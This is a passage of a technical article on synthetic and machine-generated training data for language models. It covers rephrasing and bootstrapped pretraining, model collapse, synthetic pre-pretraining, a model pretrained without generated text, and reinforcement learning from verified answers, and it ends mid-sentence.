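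| Pretraining text | Multiple choice (%) | Open questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | 42.2 | 24.3 |

The SYNTH model led by a large margin, 16 to 17 points on multiple choice and 11 to 14 on open questions. But random guessing scores about 25% on multiple choice, so those tests show almost nothing about what the other two models had learned. The researchers had also added the articles on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps found in earlier evaluations, which may have favoured SYNTH. The comparison matches only the computing used for training. When a share of the computing used to generate the corpus is included, the SYNTH model took 2,379 GPU-hours, against 945 for the Wikipedia model and 1,019 for the PDF one.

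### Getting more from the same text

English Wikipedia contains far more facts than SYNTH's seeds, so a larger supply of facts can't explain SYNTH's lead. Generated text can help a student model learn more from the same material by restating it, linking documents and adding reasoning.

#### Restating facts

Abdin and colleagues argue that if a model has seen a fact only in web forums, it will assign that fact a low probability in a chat. Rewriting the fact in the style of an assistant's answer makes it easier for the model to recall in conversation.

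Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, studied how much a developer can gain this way when human text runs short. They gave each model only a tenth of the human text that would normally suit its size. Their system, SynPro, uses small, billion-parameter generators to rewrite the text in two ways: rephrasing, which changes the wording, and reformatting, which changes the type of document. For example, reformatting turns a sentence about the American military origins of the Delphi method into a question and answer about where the method came from.

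1. The generators rewrite every document, and the new model trains on the originals and the rewrites until it stops improving.
2. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generators to suit that model.
3. The adjusted generators rewrite the same documents again, and the new versions join the training set.
4. The cycle repeats until another round brings no improvement, usually after three rounds.

The reward for a rewrite is

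r = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence

A small model scores the quality of the writing. The faithfulness score measures whether the rewrite stays true to its source. The influence score estimates whether the rewrite would teach the model something useful. The researchers calculate it by briefly training the model on a set of reference tasks and measuring how much easier the rewrite becomes to predict.

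| Model size | Human text available | Repeating it | SynPro | Fresh human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

The scores are averages over nine tests. The model in the last column read as many tokens in total as the SynPro model, but all of them were new human text. Yu and Xiong estimate that the smallest model would have needed to read about 34 billion tokens of fresh human text to match the result SynPro got with 0.8 billion.

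The two larger SynPro models did better on average than the models trained on fresh text, but not on every kind of task. At 2 billion parameters, SynPro led by 5.6 points on CommonsenseQA, which consists of questions about everyday life. It trailed by 2.6 points on HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Part of SynPro's advantage probably comes from training on questions and answers, which are rarer in ordinary web text. The reference tasks may also have helped by guiding the generators toward useful text.

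#### Linking documents

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, even though many documents are about the same thing. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the connections between documents to generate new text. Yang later included the method in *Continually Self-Improving AI*.

1. Pretrain a model on the available documents.
2. Find pairs of documents on similar subjects, such as a research paper and the code that implements it.
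3. Train the model to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
4. Give it documents from the original collection and have it write a new companion for each.
5. Pretrain a fresh model on the original and generated documents together.

The researchers explain the benefit with a simple statistical model. Suppose two documents d₁ and d₂ both derive from a concept c, such as an invention that one describes and the other uses. Then

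P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ_c P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁)

To predict the second document well, the model must first infer which concepts could underlie the first, which ordinary pretraining never directly trains it to do. The new documents then pass on what the model has learned about how documents are connected.

Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters. In the smaller experiment, they had 10 billion tokens of human text and generated 75 billion more. Over 200 billion tokens of training, adding the generated text raised average accuracy on question-answering tests by 2.17 points compared with repeating the human text 20 times. A model with 20 times as much human text gained 5.09 points, so the generated text provided about 42% of that benefit. In the larger experiment, with 50 billion human tokens and a trillion tokens of training, the gains were 0.74 and 1.50 points, so the generated text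 provided 49% of the benefit. The comparison model there had only about ten times as much human text, because the researchers had run out of unique documents.

No outside model wrote any of this text, so its knowledge came from the original human documents. But the generator also made things up. In one seed document, a forum post about coffee in San Diego, the writer thought Café Lestat used good beans but had mediocre baristas. A document generated from that post called the café a stand-out and its baristas amazing. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

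#### Adding reasoning

People often leave out their working or put it in an order that is hard for a model to learn from. Abdin and colleagues give the example of a written solution that begins with the final answer. The writer had already worked out the answer, but a model trained to predict one token at a time has to produce it before any of the steps. A generated solution can put the steps first.

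The researchers tested the effect of written-out reasoning directly by retraining the 600-million-parameter model on the same SYNTH questions and answers with the reasoning removed. Its score on open questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, mostly because it lost 9 to 10 points each on a truthfulness test and a nuclear science test. Factual recall hardly changed, and multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The reasoning therefore explains very little of SYNTH's multiple-choice lead over the Wikipedia model. The variety of questions and the answer format probably explain more.

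### What the generator adds

A few experiments help to separate the generator's contribution from that of the seeds.

Small generators seem to work best when they stay close to the source. Before its extra training, Yu and Xiong's billion-parameter generator produced reformatted text that was faithful to the source 34.8% of the time, compared with 96.1% under the full method. When they left out the reward for faithfulness, the 400-million-parameter student's average score fell from 50.3 to 48.5. The generator's additions apparently did more harm than good, as one would expect from such a small model.

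A larger generator may add more knowledge from its own pretraining. Maini and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model continue web passages in the same style. A student trained on 10 billion tokens of human text and 10 billion of these continuations scored 46.2, the same as a student trained on 20 billion tokens of human text. Repeating the 10 billion human tokens instead gave 45.5. But Llama had learned from far more text than either student, and the researchers acknowledge that the continuations may contain some of that knowledge. If so, human text from Llama's pretraining made up for the missing 10 billion tokens of human text.

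The facts in SYNTH seem to come mainly from the seeds. The researchers asked their largest model about 500 subjects from the seed articles and 600 other Wikipedia subjects of similar popularity. It declined to answer about 20% of the first group and 67% of the second. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims were correct for the first group and 62% for the second. A similar model trained on web text declined only 7% of the second group and was right 81% of the time. Gemma and Gemini could presumably have answered questions about many of those subjects, but very little of that knowledge reached the student.

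The models that wrote SYNTH supplied examples of skills that the Wikipedia articles don't show, such as answering an exam question, refusing an absurd request or marking a claim as uncertain. They had learned much of this from Gemini, which wrote 133 million tokens to train them, more than the 80 million tokens of seed text. Gemini's own abilities came from a far larger body of human writing and annotation, as did Gemma's ability to write questions.

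Training a model on a new subject still required new human documents. To adapt the 600-million-parameter model to telecommunications, the researchers generated training text from about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia and 90 million tokens of technical standards. Claude Opus 4.5 graded answers to 50 questions on a 100-point scale. The original model scored 27.8, a version trained on text generated only from the Wikipedia articles scored 58.7, and a version trained on text generated from both sources scored 67.8.

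## What happens when human data or machine-made data is taken out?

Researchers can test how much a model depends on a kind of data by removing that data, training again and comparing the results. They have done this mostly with human data, first in small sets of labelled examples and then in pretraining text. Machine-made data is harder to remove because web data collected in recent years probably contains some.

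### The last tenth of the human examples

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced human examples with generated ones in eight datasets. Four test whether a model can tell if a text supports a claim. The other four test whether it can answer questions about a passage, such as a fairy tale or a conversation.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a few human examples from a dataset and a new passage, and it generated either a claim with a label or a question with an answer. They mixed these with human examples in different proportions, keeping the total the same. They finetuned Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on human examples.

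Replacing up to 90% of the human examples did little harm on any of the datasets. Replacing the last 10% often did more harm than replacing the first 90%. In a closer comparison, models trained on 5,000 examples did significantly better when 125 of those examples were human than when none were. This held on every dataset, including one with only 500 examples, where the same proportion is about a dozen.

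Ashok and May also estimated how many generated examples it would take to match 200 human ones. They fitted a curve to the scores of models trained only on generated examples,

score = a₀ + a₁ log x

where x is the number of examples. They then added 200 human examples to a generated set and worked out which x would give the same score. On WANLI, the answer was more than 17,000 additional examples, or at least 85 for each human one. On a dataset of questions about fairy tales it was about 200,000, a figure they advise against taking literally. The curve explains why such numbers get so large. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 generated examples adds two points, the next two points take another 90,000.

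A few human examples may help so much partly because the test questions came from the same annotators. The annotators mostly asked about the beginning of a passage and used their own words. GPT-3.5 wrote longer questions, drew on more of the passage and copied more of its wording. A model could learn the annotators' habits from 125 examples and score higher without getting much better at checking claims in general.

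The experiment also removed only one kind of human input. People wrote most of the passages, and GPT-3.5's prompt included human examples even when the training set contained none. In WANLI, people had only filtered and relabelled a model's drafts, so there the researchers mostly removed human judgment rather than human writing.

### Model collapse

The damage can be much worse when a model repeatedly generates text and trains on it. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 finding by Shumailov and colleagues that models trained this way get steadily worse and can become useless. This decline, called model collapse, begins with the loss of rare cases.

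Suppose a human corpus has 1,000 documents, and a certain fact appears in only one of them. A model learns every frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the fact. The chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model, trained on the new documents, can't learn the fact or pass it on. If the fact survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The table gives the chance that a fact is still present.

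| Documents with the fact at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 27% | 16% |
| 10 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 82% |
| 100 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Common facts survive for a long time, so the text can look normal while rare facts disappear. Real models also make mistakes, which later models learn.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran five such rounds with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and short professional biographies. They first trained the model on 27,752 human biographies. In each round, the model generated a new set of biographies and was trained on that set alone. In one version, every generated biography began with 30 tokens from a human one. In the other, the prompt contained three human biographies as examples, but the model generated the whole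 text.

The model scored 42.1% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, after training on the human biographies. After five rounds, it scored 32.1% with human openings and 24.6% without them, about what guessing would give. Human openings seem to have slowed the decline. Each round's training text also became easier for the model to predict, which is consistent with unusual content disappearing. Some of the decline in scores may come from training a small model only on biographies, since the first round, on human biographies, had already lowered its score by about two points.

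#### Keeping the old human data

In these experiments, each new set of generated text replaces the data before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that model collapse no longer occurred when each model instead trained on the original human data plus all the data generated so far.

In the example above, the rare fact can't disappear if the original 1,000 documents stay in the training set, although it makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total.

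A simple mathematical model gives the same result. Suppose each model fits a linear rule with d inputs to T noisy examples, and the noise has variance σ². The first model's expected error is

V = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each new model trains only on the last one's output, every round adds the same amount of fresh error, and the total after n rounds is nV. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/n of the training set, so its noise moves the fitted rule only 1/n as far and adds V/n² to the squared error. The total is

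V (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which stays below 1.65V for any number of rounds. After ten rounds, the error is 10V with replacement and about 1.55V with accumulation.

Developers have little reason to throw away their human data, so the replacement experiments are a poor guide to what will happen to commercial models. Keeping that data as a remedy requires no new human writing, but it protects only what the data contains. A rare fact that people first wrote down last year could still be lost if later corpora hold mostly generated text.

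### How much generated text is too much?

Generated text can also harm a model in a single round of training. Zhu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, on different mixes of human text from Dolma, an open corpus, and generated textbooks and stories from Cosmopedia. Each run used 50 billion tokens. They then measured perplexity on human text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

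Perplexity on Wikipedia was 24.3 with human text alone. It rose gradually to 30.7 in the mixture with the least human text, then jumped to 46.1 with none. On European Parliament proceedings, the three figures were 30.7, 56.3 and 129.8. As in Ashok and May's experiment, removing the last of the human data hurt performance the most.

Cosmopedia's text was also much more uniform than Dolma's. Another model's perplexity was mostly below 14 on Cosmopedia but ranged from 1 to over 100 on Dolma. Zhu and colleagues tried selecting the generated documents that most resembled human ones, but this didn't help. They had more success when they kept human documents and let a model replace only the tokens it could predict with at least 99% confidence. After continued pretraining on financial text edited this way, a one-billion-parameter model averaged 50.2 on finance tasks, compared with 47.9 after training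 on the unedited text.

Rephrased text is much better training data than generated textbooks. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral 7B to rephrase web pages and to write textbooks from keywords, and compared mixtures with unfiltered web text.

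| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third rephrased pages, two thirds web text | Reaches the same loss 5–10 times faster with large training sets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% for small models trained on little data, and it rose with scale. This fits the results from Zhu and colleagues, who tested textbook-style data on a very small model.

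With a speed-up of 5–10 times, a model that needed 100 billion tokens of web text to reach a certain loss would need 10 to 20 billion tokens of the mixture. Only about 7 to 13 billion of those would be original web text, although the rest would also take its facts from web pages.

The 30% figure isn't a general rule. Kang and colleagues measured how well their models predicted various kinds of human text, not how well they answered questions. Phi-4's developers, who were mainly trying to improve reasoning, used 55% synthetic text. The comparison with unfiltered web text also overstates the benefit of rephrasing, because developers normally filter their pages, and some of the benefit may come from cleaning up bad ones.

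The results do count against a stronger claim in the theory of model collapse, that even a small share of synthetic data must eventually hold a model back. Kang and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Web text alone had the highest estimated E of all the mixtures, and one third high-quality rephrased text had the lowest. These are extrapolations from small models, and from only one round of generation.

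### Training data with no human text

Even SYNTH, the corpus that replaced ordinary pretraining text entirely, was built from Wikipedia articles. But a program can produce training data with no human writing in it. One example is Dyck, a language of brackets in which every opening bracket must have a closing one, as in ([()][]). A harder version, k-Shuffle Dyck, has many kinds of bracket and lets pairs overlap, as in ([)]. Another source is the neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life, except that a small neural network with random parameters sets the update rule.

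In pre-pretraining, researchers train a model briefly on such sequences before ordinary pretraining. They hope the model learns to track patterns over long distances before it sees any language. Lee and colleagues reported in 2026 that pre-pretraining on 164 million tokens from cellular automata reduced the perplexity of a model with 1.6 billion parameters by 5.7%.

Two papers from autumn 2026 reached different conclusions about whether synthetic pre-pretraining is worth doing. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel et al., 2026) found that it never beat natural language in tests that used equal compute. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba et al., 2026) found that it improved models with up to 7 billion parameters.

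| | Stern and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 881 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Longest training run | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Computing for the synthetic stage | Taken from a fixed budget | Added to normal pretraining |
| Main measure | Prediction of unseen web text | Average of ten benchmarks |
| Starting parameters | Compared several schemes | One fixed scheme |

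#### The case against

Stern and colleagues gave each model a fixed computing budget and spent between 0% and 10% of it on synthetic sequences. They tried this with plenty of human text, with a model trained for much longer than usual for its size, and with only 100 million tokens of human text. Even in the last case, where synthetic data should be most useful because human text is so scarce, models trained only on repeats of the same 100 million tokens predicted unseen web text better than those trained on any mixture that included synthetic sequences.

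They also reproduced the cellular automaton result and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Then they changed the size of the random numbers used to initialize the model's token representations. Both models improved, but the one without synthetic data improved more, and the gap closed. The synthetic data may therefore have helped largely by making up for poor initial values.

The synthetic stage did help models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of human text when it used extra computing instead of part of the budget, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. The models also forgot what they had learned from the synthetic sequences once training moved on to language. Mixing the sequences in throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve language prediction.

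#### The case for

Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models on k-Shuffle Dyck for 500 steps before a normal run of 10,000 steps. They tested three model sizes on four mixtures of ordinary training data, for 12 combinations, and ran a smaller test at 7 billion parameters. The average benchmark score rose by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations. The mean gain was 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion.

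Extra training doesn't seem to explain this, because 500 additional steps on ordinary text changed the averages by only −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points. The benefit appeared only with synthetic tasks that made the models better at retrieving something from much earlier in a text. Earlier researchers had supposed that the benefit was a better grasp of grammar, but it wasn't.

#### Why the results differ

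Neither the choice of measure nor model size explains why Stern and colleagues and Yamaguchi and colleagues got different results. The two main measures can disagree, since a model could get better at retrieving a name from several pages back without predicting the average word any better, but Stern and colleagues also ran benchmarks and found no consistent benefit. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw gains at 500 million and a billion parameters, close to the sizes at which Stern and colleagues saw none.

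The starting parameters and the comparison models are more likely explanations. Stern and colleagues point out that Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the starting parameters. They also criticise the usual comparison, in which a model trains on ordinary text in two stages and the training algorithm resets in between. In their own tests, the reset made the comparison model worse. Researchers could settle this by repeating the 3-billion-parameter runs with better starting parameters and a comparison model trained in one continuous run.

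Even in the favourable result, the model still needs a lot of human text. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimate that the synthetic stage saved a 3-billion-parameter model at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary training data. The longest run in the study used 100 billion tokens. When they removed web text from that data, the benefit collapsed. Bracket sequences may help a model get more from human writing, but neither paper suggests that they can replace it.

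### A model pretrained without generated text

Microsoft instead tried to keep AI-written text out of the pretraining data for MAI-Thinking-1, which it released in June 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the model has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any one token, and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers. The developers added no text written by language models and tried to remove what was already there. A detector scored web pages for AI-written text, and staff inspected websites and excluded those with a lot of it.

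Reinforcement learning then started from a model that, according to Microsoft AI, had not been trained on any reasoning traces. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

The developers' examples show how the model's reasoning changed during reinforcement learning. One example is an AIME problem whose answer is the sum of three values that meet a condition. A weak version guessed values from the numbers in the question and answered 704. A stronger version derived four candidates (8, 32, 200 and 512), ruled out 512 because it didn't meet the condition, and gave the correct answer, 240.

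#### Where models still took part

Other models helped at nearly every stage, and after pretraining they wrote much of the training text.

- Selecting pretraining text: Microsoft AI used a small Qwen model from Alibaba to find documents with nearly the same meaning, so that it could remove the surplus. A larger Qwen model graded web pages about code, with a prompt tuned on about 2,000 human labels. Models also chose which parts of some pages to keep, but they couldn't add any text.
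- Preparing problems: models extracted questions and answers from textbooks and academic documents. They also rewrote multiple-choice questions and proofs so that each had an answer to check. This produced more than 5 million problems.
- Generating tasks: the programming tasks started from 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub, which the developers reduced to 265,617 working exercises. An AI agent rewrote vague problem descriptions, and models generated further problems and tests. Another pipeline created 130,000 tasks in which the model had to use tools such as a booking system.
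- Grading: models judged answers that a program couldn't check. A reward model trained only on human preferences did some of this work.
- Self-distillation: the developers collected successful reasoning from earlier reinforcement learning, about a million examples at a time, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on it. They also trained three specialist models and combined them by training a single model on their answers.

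Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the disclosure required by European law, states that the synthetic text used directly for training came from Microsoft's internal models. Some of these models wrote reasoning to go with answers from people. Requests from users of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot served as prompts. The Qwen models influenced which human text went into pretraining.

#### Did the filters work?

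The filters probably missed some reasoning traces. The web pages run to September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1, and by then people had posted model-written reasoning widely online. DeepSeek's own web data also contained answers from OpenAI's models. A few hundred reasoning examples can noticeably change a model at the end of training, but they would probably matter much less scattered among 30 trillion tokens.

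Code is a larger gap. It makes up 54.6% of the pretraining tokens, and the GitHub data runs to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI. Microsoft AI describes filters for files that software tools generate automatically, but doesn't describe a detector for GitHub code written by a language model.

#### How much does this case prove?

MAI-Thinking-1 is good evidence that a developer can pretrain a very capable model without a stronger model to imitate, using human text and perhaps a modest amount of stray AI writing. It also suggests that human text is still scarcer in some subjects than in others.

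| Source | Different tokens available | Average times used |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 5.28 |
| General web text | 8.1 trillion | 0.55 |
| Other text in languages besides English | 8.1 trillion | 0.06 |

Microsoft AI left nearly half of its general web text unused but repeated its mathematics data more than five times. Generated text might have helped most there if it had been allowed. But few other developers could copy this approach, because the web data alone started from about 1.2 trillion crawled pages.

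The case can't show how much generated pretraining text would have added, because Microsoft AI has not reported an otherwise identical model with, say, a third of its web text rephrased. The scores show that human text was sufficient for this level of ability, but a model trained on the rephrased text might have scored higher, or reached the same scores with much less training.

Training a pair of small models would take less compute but could give the wrong answer. In an earlier test, Microsoft AI compared a mixture rich in science text with one rich in code. Small models predicted science text better when trained on the science mixture, but a model with 23 billion active parameters did better with the code mixture. The developers suspect the cause was two science sources with a lot of near-repetition, which helped the small model more than the large one. Generated text also tends to be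 repetitive, so its benefits in small models may likewise shrink in larger ones.

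## Do models that learn from their own checked answers still need human data?

Reinforcement learning on checked answers improved MAI-Thinking-1 without a stronger model to imitate. This kind of training depends on human data in a different way from distillation. The model writes its own solutions, and a verifier can add information that was in neither the model nor its training text. How much people still contribute depends on who or what checks the answers and on how much the model could already do.

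### What a verifier adds

Suppose a base model solves the library problem in one attempt out of 16. Training on that problem works as follows.

1. The model writes 16 solutions. It chooses tokens at random according to its probabilities, so the solutions differ.
2. The verifier gives each solution a reward of 1 if it ends in 285 and 0 if it doesn't.
3. A program scores each solution relative to the group, using DeepSeek's formula. The one success scores +3.87 and each failure scores −0.26.
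4. Training makes the tokens in the successful solution more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these scores.
5. The updated model attempts new problems.

The verifier checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches 285 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the full reward.

The model wrote all 16 solutions, so the only new information is which one is right. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a pass carries log₂(16) = 4 bits and a failure carries log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits. The average is 0.34 bits per attempt, and it would peak at 1 bit if the model succeeded half the time.

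A developer who simply keeps the passing solutions and trains on those gets the same 4 bits. Let P(y) be the probability that the model writes solution y, and let s be its overall success rate. The passing solutions follow a new distribution, Q(y) = P(y)/s, and the standard measure of its distance from the old one is

Σ Q(y) log₂ [Q(y) / P(y)] = log₂(1/s)

which is 4 bits when s is 1/16. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the verifier's information reaches the student without passing through the teacher.

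If the verifier is an answer key, those 4 bits come from whoever worked out the answer. A program, however, can check answers that nobody knows. To test a proposed pair of factors for a 600-digit number, it only has to multiply them. A proof checker can likewise accept a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. People wrote the checker and usually chose the question, but they didn't supply the answer. (The factors are new only in the practical sense described earlier.)

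Verdicts on whether a model's answers are correct provide little information compared with pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a training run of 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, the verdicts contain at most 0.7 megabytes of information, while the base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The verdicts can help a model choose among ways of solving a problem, but they contain far too little information to teach it mathematics from scratch.

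### Reasoning without worked examples

The model from that run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is the best-known example of a model learning to reason without worked solutions. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, with one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

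The model's behavior also changed in ways the reward didn't specify. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

People had still supplied most of the problems and the means of checking them.

| Type of problem | Number | What decides the reward |
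|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A reference answer |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Hidden tests |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 | Tests from real software projects |
| Science | 22,000 | The correct option in a multiple-choice question |
| Logic | 15,000 | A known answer or a program |

The mathematics problems came from exams and competitions. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check automatically. Programs generated some of the logic puzzles, so those needed less human work.

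Even an automatic test can depend on people's solutions. While developing R1, DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems whose original tests weren't public, so it had a model write programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek threw out any test that a correct submission failed, then kept only the remaining tests that caught incorrect submissions. Human contestants presumably wrote most of those submissions.

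Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied a similar method to a base model with a trillion parameters. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, compared with 65.3% for a version with 104 billion parameters. The larger model reached 92.5% after training on its own shortened solutions and undergoing a second round of reinforcement learning.

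The reward depended on reference answers throughout, although Tang and colleagues describe the process as free of human-annotated data. When the problems became too hard for simple matching, a Qwen model compared each response with the reference. The base model's reasoning also showed its human sources, with phrases such as "brain fart" and "I'll wing it" that Tang and colleagues suspect came from internet forums in the pretraining text.

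### What "zero data" leaves out

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also removed the human-written problems and answer keys. Their system uses one model to both set and solve programming tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and the program's output.

1. The model looks at a few earlier tasks and writes a new program and input.
2. Python runs the program, which supplies the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice.
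3. The model receives part of the task and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and the model gets a reward for solving the task.
5. The model also gets a reward for setting a useful task. This is zero if its attempts at the task all succeed or all fail, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate. A task that it solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75.

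For example, the model might write a program that returns the second-largest number in a list and choose [4, 9, 2] as the input. Python runs the program and returns 4. No person wrote the task or worked out the answer.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they report that the base model could have started without it. The best 7-billion-parameter version averaged 50.4 on programming and mathematics tests. The strongest comparable model trained on human-selected problems used 57,000 of them and averaged 48.6.

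| Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

"Zero data" refers only to the last stage of training. All four base models had already been pretrained on large amounts of human text and code, and could read the researchers' instructions, write working Python and attempt a mathematics question. With the same method, the Llama model gained less than a third as much as the Qwen model of similar size. Earlier training on code also seemed to help. The 7-billion-parameter coding model began 3.6 points behind the ordinary Qwen model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, although all the tasks in this last stage were about programs.

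A network with random parameters would have almost no chance of producing a correct answer to learn from. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance that it writes one particular ten-token program is 1 in 10⁵⁰. Many different programs would pass the check, but they are still a tiny fraction of all possible strings.

#### Why AlphaZero could start from nothing

Zhao and colleagues compare their method to AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero also learned by playing against itself, but it had no pretraining on human games. It started with random parameters, so its first moves were essentially random.

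This worked because the rules of a game define every legal move and determine who wins. Even two random players usually finish a game of Go with a winner, so the program gets useful feedback from the start. Its opponent improves at the same rate, which keeps the games at a suitable difficulty. People supplied the rules and designed the learning method, but they didn't have to give the program examples of good play.

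A language model has no comparable set of legal moves for answering questions. Almost every random string of tokens would be a wrong answer, so training would have almost nothing to reinforce. Pretraining on human data makes some of the model's attempts good enough for a verifier to reward. Absolute Zero therefore continues to learn much as AlphaZero does, but it starts from a model pretrained on human data.

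### How much could the base model already do?

If the base model could already solve a problem occasionally, reinforcement learning may mainly make it succeed more often. Researchers have tested this by training with rewards that carry no information, and by giving the base model many more attempts.

#### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. A random reward contains no information about the right answer, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from it.

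Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often reasoned by writing code, even though it had no way to run it. Random rewards increased the share of answers with such code from 65% to over 90%. Similar rewards often brought no gain for Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models, which presumably had fewer such useful habits to strengthen.

They attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 5% reaches it at 6%, but a token with a probability of 90% can never reach it, because that would require a probability of 108%. Random rewards push probabilities up about as often as down, but the upper limit holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

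Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, lists the alternative that Qwen may have seen the test questions in pretraining. When researchers gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it correctly filled in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and on an uncontaminated test only correct rewards gave stable improvements.

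Part of the original gain may also have come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the result with Qwen but found that the model's initial accuracy was probably too low, because the prompt format didn't suit the base model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen gained very little.

Contamination may not explain all of the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that none of its training datasets appear among Qwen's listed sources. It links the gains to a fall in entropy, meaning that the model's choices become less varied and more confident. *Checking the Checkers* describes evidence that clipping is too weak to explain the effect and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve, which suggests that a model's general strength matters.

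*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) later controlled for differences in the attempts themselves. It trained two versions of the same OLMo 2 model, taken from different points in its training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The results still differed, so what a model had learned beforehand affected how it responded to the new data.

These explanations differ on how the gains arise, but each relies on something the model already had, whether a habit, general ability or memorised questions. The results show that an improvement on an old test can greatly exaggerate how much the model learned from the verifier, but they don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary.

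#### Many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured models' pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

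An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true:

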